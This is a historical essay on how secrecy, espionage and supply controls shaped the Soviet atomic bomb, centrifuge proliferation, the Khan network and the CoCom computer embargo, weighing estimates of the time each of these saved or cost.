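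After Hiroshima, Stalin put the bomb ahead of almost everything else. On 20 August 1945 he created a Special Committee that could give orders to any ministry, and chose the secret police chief, Lavrentii Beria, to lead it. Pyotr Kapitsa, a physicist on the committee, complained to Stalin that Beria knew no physics and that "the conductor has to understand the score, not only wave his baton". Kapitsa lost his seat on the committee that December and his institute the next year, but Stalin did not have him arrested.

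To save time, Beria's managers began each stage before the previous one was proven to work. Engineers started designing the first plutonium-producing reactor in March 1946, nine months before Kurchatov's experimental reactor in Moscow first ran. In April 1946 the government founded a secret weapons laboratory at Sarov, about 400 kilometres from Moscow, and later fenced off the town and removed it from maps. The production reactor, in the Urals, reached full power in June 1948 but broke down repeatedly, and engineers shut it for major repairs from January to March 1949. A nearby chemical plant delivered its first plutonium in February, and metalworkers did not finish the bomb's plutonium parts until early August. The government's plan of June 1946 had called for test models by September 1947, so even with Stalin's full support the project ran almost two years late.

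The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in Kazakhstan on 29 August 1949. Beria immediately telephoned a Soviet physicist who had watched an American test in the Pacific in 1946 and asked him whether this explosion looked the same.

### The workforce and the cost

Holloway estimates that hundreds of thousands of people worked on the Soviet project in the late 1940s, including builders, many of whom were prisoners. About 45,000 people, most of them prisoners, built the plutonium complex in the Urals in 1947 and 1948. Another 7,000 prisoners worked on a plant for separating uranium-235. If one of them far exceeded his daily quota, that day counted as three days of his sentence. The uranium mines in Central Asia had 565 workers in April 1945 and more than 18,000 by early 1950.

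The project's cost in money is harder to establish, and a total in rubles would understate it. Prisoners did much of the building for little or no pay, and ministries had to hand over factories, equipment and staff when the Special Committee asked for them. American intelligence identified about three million dollars' worth of goods that Soviet buyers had apparently acquired in the United States for the atomic programme, mostly between 1946 and 1948. The purchases included the machinery for a complete plant to extract radium from uranium waste.

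Fear motivated the project's managers. In 1948, when the separation plant was producing almost nothing useful, Beria told its staff to fix it within three months or "prepare rusks", meaning dried bread to take to prison. Veterans of the project said that he kept a list of who would receive which medal if the first test succeeded, and who would be shot or jailed if it failed. The rush also damaged the environment and workers' health.

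### The spies and what they delivered

Soviet agents in Britain, Canada and the United States passed on roughly 10,000 pages about the bomb. The most important documents came from a few people, less than 0.1 percent of the Manhattan Project's workforce.

Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist and communist who had fled the Nazis to Britain, joined the British bomb project in 1941 and offered his help to the Soviet embassy. In 1944 he went to Los Alamos with the British scientists, and he gave the Soviets their most detailed account of the plutonium bomb. Theodore Hall, an American physicist, was 19 when he approached the Soviets in 1944. He told them that the Soviet Union should not have to face blackmail at a peace conference. David Greenglass, a machinist at Los Alamos, supplied information about parts of the bomb. His testimony later helped convict his sister, Ethel Rosenberg, and her husband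 Julius, who were executed. Alan Nunn May, a British physicist working in Canada, handed over documents and tiny samples of fissile material.

Much of the early material came from other sources. In July 1943 Kurchatov reviewed 237 American reports, including 55 on the chemistry of uranium and 14 on plutonium and neptunium, an element that decays into plutonium. Ord credits them to an unidentified physicist code-named "Perseus", but Wellerstein (2015), in *Why spy?*, suggests that "Perseus" might be a hoax or a mistranslation.

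Fuchs and Hall each gave the Soviets the design of the plutonium bomb, using different couriers. Because the two accounts agreed, Moscow could be more confident that the FBI had not planted a false design. This mattered a great deal to scientists who had reason to think they would be killed if a test failed.

Most of the spies acted out of conviction. According to Ord, Soviet recruiters found that physicists responded better to appeals to the good of the world than to money. It also helped that the Soviet Union was an ally until 1945. The United States openly sent it weapons and industrial information under the Lend-Lease aid programme. Soviet officials called the stolen material "Super Lend-Lease" and flew it home from the same airfield as the official aid.

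### Why counterintelligence missed the spies

The Manhattan Project's security service did not catch any spies at Los Alamos, despite its surveillance. Groves later told Congress that it had focused more on preventing leaks and careless talk than on finding disloyal staff. Hiding the project from politicians may also have drawn effort away from countering Soviet spying. The FBI and army intelligence, which disliked each other, shared responsibility for catching spies.

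The spies were also hard to spot because they did their ordinary jobs well. Hans Bethe said that Fuchs had worked very hard for the Americans, the British and the Russians. Fuchs said he kept his friendships and his spying in separate compartments of his mind, which he called a "controlled schizophrenia". He also benefited from the rule that let scientists talk freely inside the laboratory, since a capable theorist could learn about much of the work without asking suspicious questions.

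Stricter vetting might have kept some spies out, but many of the best physicists had left-wing friends or opinions. If all of them had been excluded, the project would have lost people it could not easily replace, including Oppenheimer.

After the war, American codebreakers began to read Soviet intelligence cables from the 1940s, and in 1949 British and American investigators matched details in them to Fuchs's career. Fuchs, who was back in Britain working at its atomic research centre, confessed in January 1950, and a British court sentenced him to 14 years in prison. The cables also pointed to Hall, who admitted nothing when the FBI questioned him. The US government never charged him, because using the cables in court would have revealed that it could read them.

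### How Kurchatov used the stolen material

Intelligence helped Kurchatov most by showing him which approaches worked. In 1940 Soviet physicists had calculated that a reactor would need uranium enriched in uranium-235, which nobody in the country could produce. They had considered only a uniform mixture of uranium and a material that slows neutrons. In 1943 intelligence reports showed that the Americans and British were working on reactors that used natural uranium. Soviet physicists then reexamined their assumption of a uniform mixture and found a suitable arrangement almost at once.

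Kurchatov learned from the same reports that a reactor would produce plutonium and that plutonium could fuel a bomb. Oleynikov notes that before the war, Soviet physicists had favoured the gas centrifuge, a fast-spinning cylinder, for separating uranium-235. After reading the intelligence, Kurchatov shifted the emphasis to gaseous diffusion, which pushes uranium gas through porous barriers, because the Americans were using it. Engineers later made the centrifuge far more efficient than diffusion, so copying the Americans led the Soviet Union to use a worse method for a time.

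Kurchatov feared that some of the intelligence material might have been fabricated to mislead Soviet scientists, so he and Khariton had their colleagues test the American results with calculations and experiments. Only a few people knew where the ideas came from. Everyone else received general instructions and had to justify each choice for themselves, and many learned only in the 1990s that they had been following an American design. Because of this secrecy, the project lost some of the time that the spies had saved.

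Khariton, who was in charge of designing the bomb, said it would have been irresponsible to test anything but the proven American design in 1949. Soviet scientists were working on a better design, and they slowed that work to copy the American bomb. Their own design, tested in 1951, weighed about half as much as the copy and was twice as powerful.

### The part played by German scientists

The Soviet teams that searched Germany for uranium in 1945 also looked for scientists and equipment. About 40 Soviet atomic scientists took part. Kurchatov's laboratory had fewer than 100 staff at the time, so research in Moscow must have almost stopped for about two months. Some Germans went to the Soviet Union willingly, but others had little choice. The uranium expert Nikolaus Riehl agreed to join two Soviet "colonels" for a few days of talks in Berlin. "The few days lasted for 10 years," he recalled.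 By the end of 1948 about 300 German specialists and skilled workers were in the Soviet Union.

Soviet officials kept the German scientists away from bomb design. Most worked on separating uranium-235, which the first Soviet bomb did not use, so this work could not have brought the 1949 test forward. The main exception was Riehl's group, which helped a factory near Moscow turn uranium into the pure metal that the reactors needed. Riehl received the Soviet Union's highest civilian award after the test.

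Accounts differ even on how much the Germans helped with uranium separation. German experts visited the troubled diffusion plant in 1948, and Shamberg, relying on a Soviet participant's account, writes that they were astonished by its scale and could offer no help. Oleynikov credits one of the visitors, the chemist Peter Thiessen, with proposing part of the solution to the corrosion that was ruining the machines. Soviet veterans had reason to play down foreign help during and after the Cold War, and the German visitors had reason to emphasize their own role. Thiessen received a top Soviet prize for his work on uranium separation, which suggests that the government valued his help.

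Equipment may have mattered as much as people. For several years after the war, most of the electronic parts in Soviet atomic laboratories came from Germany, and the control board at the test site used two hundred relays from a factory that had made V-2 rockets.

Kurchatov estimated that captured German uranium saved the Soviet project about a year. His estimate leaves out the German scientists and instruments, but it is a better guide than Oleynikov's, which is that German resources of all kinds saved up to five years. Oleynikov's figure is probably much too high. He assumes that without German help the Soviets would have taken roughly the ten years that American intelligence had once expected, but the forecasters had also underestimated Stalin's ability to command resources.

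### How much time the spies saved

In *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), Holloway estimated that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without intelligence about the American one, implying that spying saved two to three years. He based this on the strength of Soviet physics and chemistry and on how far Soviet research had got by 1941. He reached the estimate by informed judgment after studying the project closely, without calculating it from a work schedule.

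Other estimates are lower. Shamberg cites Russian publications that say the American design saved a year of work. Ord says the usual estimate is one to two years, and reports that the historian Richard Rhodes settled on two. Rhodes's main reason was that the spies told Moscow about plutonium in March 1943, and that without them it would have had to wait for the Smyth Report in August 1945.

Rhodes probably overstates the gain. Between those dates Kurchatov had a few dozen scientists and too little uranium for even a small reactor, so he could not have built a plutonium plant however much he knew. He used the time to plan the reactor and set purity standards for its uranium and graphite, and Soviet industry had a process for making the graphite by August 1945. That head start saved some time, but surely less than the full 29 months.

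Michael Gordin is the most sceptical that espionage saved the Soviets time. In *Red Cloud at Dawn* he stresses how laboriously Soviet scientists checked and adapted the intelligence they received, and he thinks it an open question whether they saved any time, though he grants that the spies "surely saved much uncertainty". Wellerstein also finds the time saved hard to quantify, because the Soviets redid the work independently and most of the labour went into making fissile material.

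Yet checking an answer usually takes less work than finding it. A team that knows a design has worked can stop looking for alternatives and concentrate on building it. Espionage also reduced the risk that the Soviet project would hit a dead end and lose years. Lowering that risk brings the average date of success forward, even if the most likely date does not change.

The Soviets' own bomb design offers some evidence of how much time espionage saved. They began experiments on it in spring 1948 and tested it in September 1951, two years after they tested their copy of the American bomb. Without the American design, they might have reached a similar point in 1951, which fits the early end of Holloway's range. The comparison is inexact because making the copy delayed work on their own design but also taught them things that helped it.

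The plutonium supply limited how much a stolen design could help. Soviet designers had solved their main problems by January 1949, but metalworkers did not finish the plutonium parts until August. If the designers had taken a year longer, the test might have been delayed by less than a year. This evidence doesn't support a precise estimate, but a saving of one to two years seems more likely than none or three.

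A gap of that size could have affected the Korean War. Stalin rejected Kim Il Sung's early requests to support an invasion of South Korea, then agreed in 1950, partly because he thought the Soviet bomb would discourage the Americans from fighting.

### How stolen knowledge weakened the ore policy

American secrecy and the attempt to corner uranium depended partly on each other. A country with little good ore would have found it slow and expensive to separate enough uranium-235 for a bomb, and Soviet experience supports this. Even after Beria's threats, the diffusion plant could enrich uranium to only 75 percent, so a second plant had to finish the enrichment. The Soviet Union did not have a bomb that used uranium-235 until 1951. If Moscow had relied on uranium-235 alone, the American monopoly would have lasted about two years longer.

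Kurchatov learned of the cheaper plutonium route to a bomb from the stolen reports, which also corrected the mistake that had made reactors look impossible without enriched uranium. From 1943, he therefore knew how to make a bomb from the small amount of uranium his government could hope to find.

The spies also exposed the ore policy. In February 1945 one of them, probably the British diplomat Donald Maclean, reported that the Americans and British were cornering the world's uranium. The next month Beria proposed sending search teams to Germany. He also wanted German technology and scientists, so the report may not have been the reason, but it must have made uranium seem more urgent.

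The Americans undermined their own policy of denying the Soviets uranium ore in August 1945, when they revealed in the Smyth Report that plutonium worked. Without the spies, Soviet scientists would have learned of the plutonium route then. The spies' leak therefore shortened the policy's protection by about two years, but the Soviets had almost no uranium to use during that time. In the longer run, the policy failed because of mines in Eastern Europe, which supplied Moscow with 978 tons of uranium in 1949, almost five times as much as its own mines in Central Asia.

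### How the United States discovered the test

American and British intelligence had no agents inside the Soviet atomic programme, so they tracked the German scientists who had gone to work for it. Lowenhaupt's *On the Soviet Nuclear Scent* describes how analysts intercepted the scientists' letters to their families. Soviet censors cut anything sensitive, and every letter carried the same Moscow post office box as its return address, but analysts could still tell from the letters who was working with whom. Defectors provided more information, including one who reported in 1947 that Riehl's group was making uranium metal in quantity.

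British analysts did not work out where a group of German biophysicists had gone until 1951, when they compared remarks about the weather in the scientists' letters with Soviet weather charts. The letters had come from the southern Urals, close to the reactor that had made the plutonium for the first Soviet bomb.

The early clues still persuaded the US Air Force to start watching for a Soviet test two years before anyone expected one. An atomic explosion throws radioactive dust high into the air, where wind carries it for thousands of kilometres. So the Air Force fitted weather aircraft with paper filters and flew them regularly over the northern Pacific, downwind of the Soviet Union.

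On 3 September 1949, five days after the test, an aircraft flying from Japan to Alaska picked up unusually radioactive dust on its filters. The Air Force flew more missions to collect samples. Chemists found fresh fission products in the dust and used their decay to date the explosion to the end of August. A panel of scientists that included Oppenheimer reviewed the evidence and agreed that the dust came from a bomb. President Truman announced the news on 23 September.

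Soviet leaders had not expected the Americans to find out about the test. They had kept quiet because, as Gordin explains, they feared that it might provoke an American attack before they had built up a stockpile. In November 1947, when they had no bomb, their foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, had instead hinted that the atomic secret "has long ceased to be a secret", apparently to discourage an attack. Soviet public statements were thus a poor guide to the programme's progress, and without the aircraft the Americans might have gone on believing in their monopoly for some time after losing it.

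### What determined the length of the monopoly

The American monopoly lasted four years and six weeks. The Soviet Union spent most of that time building mines, reactors and chemical plants. By Gordin's count, the American crash programme took about three and a half years, and no country has since built a bomb faster. The Soviets took four years from Stalin's decision of August 1945. A Soviet test before early 1949 would therefore have been unlikely even if the United States had shared everything it knew.

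American secrecy and uranium purchases together therefore seem to have delayed the first Soviet bomb by only a few months. If secrecy had kept the spies out, the monopoly might have lasted until about 1951. The time saved by espionage and by German uranium overlapped, because designers and reactor builders were working at the same time, so adding the two would overstate how much later the bomb would have come without either.

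The priority that Stalin gave the project mattered at least as much, as Britain's slower progress with less money and no prison labour suggests.

After testing its first copy of the bomb, the Soviet Union was still far from parity with the United States. It began producing bombs in small numbers in 1950 and stored them disassembled. By 1953 it had about 100 nuclear weapons, while the United States had 1,169.

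## The gas centrifuge and the limits of nuclear supply controls

The American atomic monopoly depended partly on the size of the plants that separated uranium-235. Few countries could pay for such plants, and none could easily hide them. The gas centrifuge, a spinning cylinder that Soviet physicists had favoured before the war, separates uranium-235 on a far smaller scale. Once it worked, governments trying to stop the spread of nuclear weapons had to control a process that was cheap and easy to conceal.

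*Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan, 2025) quotes a comparison of gaseous diffusion and centrifuges by Scott Kemp, an MIT nuclear scientist who once advised the State Department. At its wartime peak, the gaseous-diffusion plant at Oak Ridge employed about 12,000 people and covered 44 acres under a single roof. By 1945 it used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. By the 1960s, a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a centrifuge plant that enriched enough uranium for one bomb a year. It would fit in a high-school cafeteria and run on one diesel generator, and in 2014 it might have cost as little as $20 million. The comparison exaggerates the gap because the Americans built Oak Ridge to supply an arsenal, but a country that wants only a few bombs does not need a plant on that scale.

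### From Virginia to the Soviet Union and back

In 1919 physicists first suggested separating isotopes in a centrifuge, and in 1934 Jesse Beams of the University of Virginia separated chlorine isotopes this way (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008, *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation*). In 1941 the American bomb programme gave the centrifuge nearly four times as much money as gaseous diffusion. But managers concentrated all the work in Beams's laboratory, where the machines kept breaking down, and they dropped the method in 1944.

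Wellerstein (2012) reports in *Zippe's Centrifuges* that Kemp thinks the wartime centrifuge could have worked. The engineering ideas that later fixed it mostly dated from around 1900, so the materials and factories of the 1940s were not the obstacle. Beams did not find the right design, and nobody else in the programme was looking for one. After the war the Americans had working diffusion plants, so they had little reason to try again.

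In the Soviet Union, by contrast, captured German and Austrian scientists kept working on the centrifuge. In the early 1950s two of them, Max Steenbeck and Gernot Zippe, solved the problems that Beams could not. Outsiders saw little sign of this. In 1955 a returned prisoner told the CIA that one of the Germans on the project doubted industry would ever use the method, according to the National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* (2012).

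The Soviet government released Zippe in 1956. American intelligence soon found him, and from 1958 he reproduced his Soviet work at the University of Virginia, where Beams still worked. The project was not secret. The United States had once led the world in centrifuge design, as Kemp (2009) points out in *Gas Centrifuge Theory and Development*, but now relied on Zippe, a former Soviet prisoner, to catch up.

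### The secrecy agreement of 1960

Washington had tried to keep centrifuges from other countries even before it thought they worked well. In 1954 Brazil asked to buy three small machines from a company in West Germany, which the Allies still occupied. The machines would have taken many years to produce enough uranium for a bomb, and the admiral in charge of the Brazilian effort said he did not want a bomb. The State Department still judged the sale "contrary to U.S. interests", and the occupation authorities blocked it. *The Gas Centrifuge Secret* (Burr, 2015) reconstructs the episode from declassified files. The occupation ended soon afterwards, and within a few years Brazil had its centrifuges.

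Zippe's results made the problem look more serious. Marshall (1959), the Atomic Energy Commission's director of classification, argued in *Cooperation in the Field of Gas Centrifuge* that the design had to be secret so it would not help an "unfriendly nation" build weapons. In February 1960 Union Carbide, which managed Oak Ridge for the commission, estimated how long different kinds of countries would need to produce bomb-grade uranium with centrifuges. It revised the estimates in 1964.

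| Type of country | 1960 estimate | 1964, without knowledge of American work | 1964, with some knowledge of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly industrial, such as West Germany or Sweden | 5 years | 8 years | 5 years |
| Intermediate, such as Israel or Brazil | 6.5 years | 9 years | 7 years |
| Non-industrial, such as Cuba or Egypt | 8 years, with foreign help | could not do it alone | 9 years, with foreign advisers and equipment |

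The 1964 figures amount to an official estimate that secrecy added two or three years to the work. Kemp thinks the work was easier than this estimate implies. He notes that a Union Carbide team of no more than 15 people learned to make the machines and ran a group of them together within 15 months. However, that team started from Zippe's design and worked for a company with long experience of enriching uranium, so a team elsewhere would probably have taken longer.

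In July 1960 American officials asked the West Germans, the Dutch and the British to keep new centrifuge research secret. The British already did. The Germans and Dutch had been working in the open because they wanted cheap fuel for power stations. West Germany had promised not to make nuclear weapons, and its diplomats worried that secret nuclear research would look like a bomb project. Both governments nevertheless agreed, the Dutch in early 1961. Washington now needed Europeans to keep their own research secret, whereas in 1946 the Netherlands and Norway had asked Washington for secret nuclear information, as Kleemans notes in a study of the period.

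The effort also publicised the machine. Someone leaked the talks to a trade newsletter, and in October 1960 American newspapers ran front-page stories under headlines such as "New Device May Expand Nuclear Club".

John McCone, the commission's chairman, had limited expectations of the policy. When he briefed Congress's atomic energy committee in August 1960, the committee's chairman asked how secret the centrifuge could be if the Russians already had it. McCone conceded that a country like Switzerland could develop one if it chose, but thought controls "worth trying". The aim was to protect later improvements, since the basic knowledge was already public. Senator Albert Gore Sr. asked whether Brazil really could not copy a machine it had bought. Marshall said it could not, because the Brazilians did not know how to make centrifuges. In 1824, British cotton manufacturers had made much the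 same argument about their machines.

The four governments kept the later secrets to a small group. By the end of 1966, no more than about 600 Americans had held clearances for centrifuge work, compared with 20,000 for gaseous diffusion. But around January 1967, a commission task force admitted that a determined country might still make significant progress from unclassified information.

### The treaty and the supplier lists

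Governments agreed on the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968, and it took effect in 1970. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted inspections. In return, the nuclear powers promised to help them with civilian nuclear energy and eventually to disarm. According to Knox and Squassoni (2021), 57 states had joined by the end of 1970, and the treaty now has 191 parties. They write that most observers credit it with playing the main part in halting the spread of nuclear weapons.

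The treaty lets members enrich uranium for power stations under inspection. This rule worked better when enrichment required giant plants than it does with centrifuges. Wood and his colleagues note that a centrifuge plant large enough to fuel one commercial reactor could instead produce material for dozens of bombs a year. Inspectors are supposed to detect cheating early enough for other governments to respond, but a centrifuge plant can switch to making bomb material quickly. A secret plant is also hard to find, and an Oak Ridge chemist concluded in 1961 that the chances of locating one were very poor.

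In 1974 India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied. The same year, a committee of exporting countries published a list of nuclear goods that they would sell only if the buyer accepted inspections. The Nuclear Suppliers Group issued separate guidelines in 1978. By the time of its *INFCIRC/254/Rev.10/Part 1* (2011), the group had 46 member governments, including Russia, China and Brazil. The early lists covered goods designed for nuclear use and mostly left out ordinary industrial equipment that could also serve a nuclear programme. The group added controls on such equipment in 1992, in response to the discovery of Iraq's secret programme.

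Controls aimed at the most efficient process can also miss a less efficient one. In the 1980s Iraq chose the electromagnetic method as its main route to a bomb. That method had helped to make the Hiroshima bomb, but the Oak Ridge chemist had dismissed it as too inefficient for anyone to use again.

### The Khan network

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, was working in the Netherlands in the mid-1970s for Urenco, the British, West German and Dutch enrichment consortium. After India's nuclear test, he copied centrifuge designs and took them home to Pakistan. His organisation then bought equipment from suppliers in several countries, much of which had ordinary industrial uses, and built a secret plant at Kahuta. The United States made only a half-hearted effort to slow the programme because it had other Cold War priorities in the region.

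Khan later sold what he had collected. Iran received its first drawings and parts in 1987 and kept its programme secret until 2002. He also sold to Libya and North Korea. Iraq turned down his offer because it suspected a trap. American and British intelligence penetrated the network, and in 2003 they had a German-owned ship, the *BBC China*, stopped on its way to Libya with centrifuge parts on board. Libya gave up its programme, and most of the equipment went to the United States. The United Nations Security Council then passed Resolution 1540, which requires every country to adopt strict export controls and make private trade of this kind a crime.

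Analysts disagree about how much the network helped its customers. Albright and Hinderstein, who tracked it, think that without Khan, Iran would probably not have learned to enrich uranium with centrifuges. Montgomery, in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, argues that Khan slowed the spread of the bomb. Khan stole a design that Urenco had already abandoned. The plans were incomplete and did not explain the designers' choices. Pakistan had intended to build a simpler machine but dropped that idea to use the stolen plans. North Korea did better because it chose a later Pakistani model and learned to make the parts itself, but the bomb it tested in 2006 used plutonium.

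Iran's record fits Montgomery's argument better. Iran had centrifuge drawings in 1987 but did not test its first complete set of 164 linked centrifuges until 2006, though it suspended the programme for part of that time. Even so, it might have had no programme without Khan's help. Montgomery has to assume that Iran would have had the confidence to design its own centrifuge without that help, but he says that Khan's customers lacked that confidence.

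### Kemp's study of national programmes

*The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (Kemp, 2014) compares the centrifuge programmes of about twenty countries. Kemp interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen nations, including Pakistan and Iran, examined what the basic machine requires, and used formerly secret American and British studies. He concluded that nearly any state could now build the simple type of centrifuge developed by the 1960s, without foreign help or goods on the control lists, because its design has stayed the same while the skills and machine tools of ordinary countries have improved. In his view, the technical barrier disappeared during the 1970s and 1980s, as suppliers were writing their lists.

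Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), a news report on the study, reports that 14 countries succeeded with "only a minimum of technical and human resources". Countries that developed the simple design themselves took two years on average, while Pakistan took six with a stolen design. These figures measure only the time to a working centrifuge design, after which a country would still need to build a plant and then a weapon.

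The study also covers only countries that had centrifuge programmes, so it cannot show how many others never started because controls made the equipment hard to get. Several of these countries, including Sweden and Italy, were industrial and had good engineers. Kemp infers from the simplicity of the machine that a poorer state could do as well today. This is reasonable, but he has less evidence for it than for his finding about the past.

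Kemp would keep controls because they still make high-performance centrifuges and other routes to a bomb harder, and they force a country to solve problems for itself. They can also hinder states that run research badly, such as Libya and possibly Iraq. He objects to policy that treats them as the main defence. A control designed around one level of difficulty weakens as the task gets easier, and efficiency gains weaken controls on AI chips in the same way.

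### Controls as a source of warning

Some of Kemp's critics question how often states work alone. At a Carnegie Endowment (2010) event, the political scientist Matthew Kroenig and David Albright discussed how states, firms and smugglers supply nuclear programmes. Kroenig counts at least fourteen transfers of sensitive nuclear technology between 1958 and 2002. If most weapons programmes seek foreign help, supplier controls still matter, even if the programmes could in principle do without it.

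Montgomery also sees a use for controls that fail to keep goods out. Khan's customers all needed the same parts, so intelligence agencies could learn from their orders what to look for. Libya's programme and parts of Iran's came to light while both were still small enough to bargain over. Their exposure also revealed details that helped saboteurs damage Iran's centrifuges, most famously with the Stuxnet computer virus.

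Such warnings work only against countries that buy abroad, because a state that follows Kemp's route and makes everything at home places no suspicious orders. Controls are therefore most effective against states with weak industries. The strongest argument for them is that these states have included some of the ones that most worried other governments.

Diplomats did not always make good use of the time they gained. Britain and the United States persuaded Libya to disarm. But Iran, which suspended enrichment in November 2003, resumed it in January 2006 after offers of reactor technology and guaranteed fuel had failed to persuade it otherwise.

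### Ability or motive

Only nine countries have nuclear weapons. Kemp thinks most of the others hold back because they do not want the weapons enough. In MIT News' *3 Questions* he says that most states with centrifuges are satisfied with knowing they could build a bomb if they needed one. They have trade and security ties with countries that oppose the spread of nuclear weapons, and breaking those ties would lose them more than they would gain. He would therefore put more effort into reducing the threats that make states want a bomb and into shaming leaders who seek one.

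Montgomery agrees that weak motives explain why Japan, Sweden and West Germany never went far, and why Brazil and Argentina stopped. But he gives ability a larger role. Libya had centrifuge drawings but lacked competent managers and skilled engineers, and poor organisation has ruined programmes whose leaders badly wanted a weapon.

Peter Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which carries out the inspections, supports Kemp's view in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*. He counts only nine states known or suspected to have done secret nuclear work after joining the treaty. All but Iraq and Syria gave it up, or were persuaded to, well short of a bomb. He thinks members value the treaty because it spares them an arms race with their neighbours.

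Controls can also make countries less willing to seek nuclear weapons. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2022) argues that a country with a civilian nuclear industry is more likely to be caught if it starts a weapons programme, and has more to lose from sanctions. These risks come largely from policies that governments adopted because they feared civilian nuclear power would spread the bomb. If so, supply controls restrain even countries that could do without foreign suppliers, because they make an attempt riskier.

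Supply controls can also strengthen support for the programmes they are meant to stop. Wood and his colleagues observe that efforts to deny countries the centrifuge helped make it a symbol of power, and that the governments of Pakistan and Iran used that symbolism to win popular support for their programmes. Many states that oppose nuclear weapons also resent rules that let some countries enrich uranium but not others.

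## CoCom and the Western embargo on computers for the Soviet bloc

The nuclear supplier rules covered a narrow range of goods and applied to buyers worldwide. From 1949 the United States and its allies also ran a much broader embargo against the communist countries, covering machine tools, metals, chemicals, electronics and, from 1958, computers. They agreed on its terms in the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), which met in Paris until 1994.

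Computers are the best test of this embargo, because the allies guarded them closely and the Soviet Union tried hard to get them. Soviet engineers had their first computer working in 1951, only two years after the first comparable British machine. By the early 1970s they were seven or eight years behind, although Soviet agents had spent years collecting Western technology.

### An embargo without a treaty

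CoCom grew out of talks that the American government began with its West European allies in 1948. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979), a study for Congress, describes how it worked. The committee opened in January 1950 with seven members: the United States, Britain, France, Italy, the Netherlands, Belgium and Luxembourg. Eight more countries, including West Germany and Japan, joined by 1953. The members signed no treaty and probably had no written agreement. They kept the proceedings secret, partly because publicity might have forced some of them to leave.

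CoCom's decisions had to be unanimous, so one government could block another's sale, but nobody could punish a government that went ahead anyway. By one State Department official's count, members invoked their "national interest" to override the committee only about 12 times in 30 years. More often, a government kept an awkward case out of the committee, as Britain did when it first proposed selling Harrier jets to China.

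At first American aid kept the allies in the embargo. In 1949 the United States gave Western Europe almost $6.3 billion in aid, while all trade between Western and Eastern Europe came to about $1.8 billion. Under the Battle Act, the United States could end aid to any country that shipped embargoed goods to the communist bloc, though no president ever did so. By 1955 trade between Western and Eastern Europe was worth more than the aid.

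CoCom had separate lists for weapons, nuclear equipment and industrial goods with possible military uses. The industrial list caused most of the arguments. Members agreed not to sell the most sensitive goods on it without the committee's permission. They could sell some others in limited quantities, and the rest without a quantity limit if they reported the sale and monitored how the buyer used the goods.

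American law went further than CoCom's rules. The Commerce Department controlled American goods even after they were sold abroad, so a French firm that wanted to resell an American machine to Moscow needed an American licence. According to Galeev and Sastry's *The Cold War History of Export Controls*, none of the other 16 countries that eventually belonged to CoCom had such a rule. French businessmen complained that Washington could use the rule to delay their exports while American firms won the orders. Neutral Sweden and Switzerland stayed out of CoCom but usually cooperated informally.

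### The list and its exceptions

CoCom never published its list. Two researchers estimated its length from the lists that individual members published and from interviews, and the Office of Technology Assessment reprinted their figures.

| Year and month | Items under embargo |
|---|---|
| 1949 (Nov.) | 86 |
| 1951 (Nov.) | 270 |
| 1952 (Jan.) | 285 |
| 1954 (March) | 265 |
| 1954 (Aug.) | 170 |
| 1958 (July) | 118 |
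| 1965 (Aug.) | 161 |
| 1972 (Sept.) | 151 |
| 1976 (March) | 149 |

The list more than tripled during the Korean War and shrank after it, when tensions eased and the Europeans pressed for more trade. From the mid-1960s the number of items hardly changed. But that number is only a rough guide to how strict the embargo was, because members spent most of each review updating the technical descriptions of goods already on the list.

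In practice, the embargo allowed exceptions. A firm that wanted to sell an embargoed item could ask its government to request a one-time exception, and the members' representatives met weekly to consider these requests. The value of approved exceptions rose from $11 million in 1967 to $214 million in 1977.

| Year | Requests | Approved | Rejected | Value of approved sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 1,380 | 1,243 | 12 | $119 million |
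| 1975 | 1,798 | 1,646 | 22 | $185 million |
| 1976 | 1,057 | 884 | 36 | $162 million |
| 1977 | 1,087 | 836 | 31 | $214 million |

At the end of the year, the remaining requests were either still pending or withdrawn. The small number of rejections doesn't show that the embargo was a formality, because firms had little reason to apply for sales they expected to be refused. Applying also took time. Members were supposed to decide within 18 days, but the United States broke this rule more often than any other member, and its own exporters waited an extra 40 days on average for CoCom's approval.

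The United States was the strictest member and cast the objection in 30 of the 31 cases that failed in 1977. It also submitted about half of all requests, which the Europeans called hypocrisy. American firms led the world in computers, which accounted for between half and two thirds of the value of approved sales from 1973 to 1977.

### Stricter rules for China

China faced tighter controls than the Soviet Union for part of this period. During the Korean War the allies set up a separate China Committee, known as ChinCom, to administer harsher restrictions on trade with China and North Korea. They dropped this "China differential" in 1957. *Computers for China* (Gong, 2025) shows that the allies introduced a new one in 1969 to hinder Chinese nuclear testing. They simplified licensing of 42 items for the Soviet Union but not for China.

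Computers were the hardest item to agree on. At a CoCom meeting in October 1968, the American delegation argued that computers could improve the design of nuclear warheads and the accuracy of missiles. It also argued that China should get none. Japan objected to tighter controls. A month later, Britain proposed letting communist countries buy computers for civilian work such as geological surveys and population censuses, and the Americans refused.

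After President Nixon began to improve relations with China in 1971, the allies raced to sell there. The Japanese government wanted Prime Minister Kakuei Tanaka to take computers to China as gifts on his visit in September 1972, but CoCom would not allow it. To sell more, the allies had to persuade one another to relax the rules, which they gradually did. By March 1975 they had removed 41 of the 42 items, leaving only computers.

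### Soviet computing before the decision to copy

*Soviet Computing and Technology Transfer* (Goodman, 1979) covers the history of the Soviet computer industry up to the late 1970s. After the war, the Soviet government tried to buy ENIAC, the first large electronic digital computer, from the Americans. Soviet engineers then built the MESM, the first stored-program computer in continental Europe, and in 1953 the Soviet Union became the third country to put a computer into serial production. Western journals helped the engineers, but the Soviet Union imported hardly any machines.

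CoCom first put controls on computers in 1958. The next year the Soviet Union bought a British Elliott 802, its first complete Western computer. It bought fewer Western computers than it could have, and Goodman thinks it made poor use of those it had. Soviet travel restrictions kept specialists from meeting their Western colleagues, which limited how much the specialists could learn from them.

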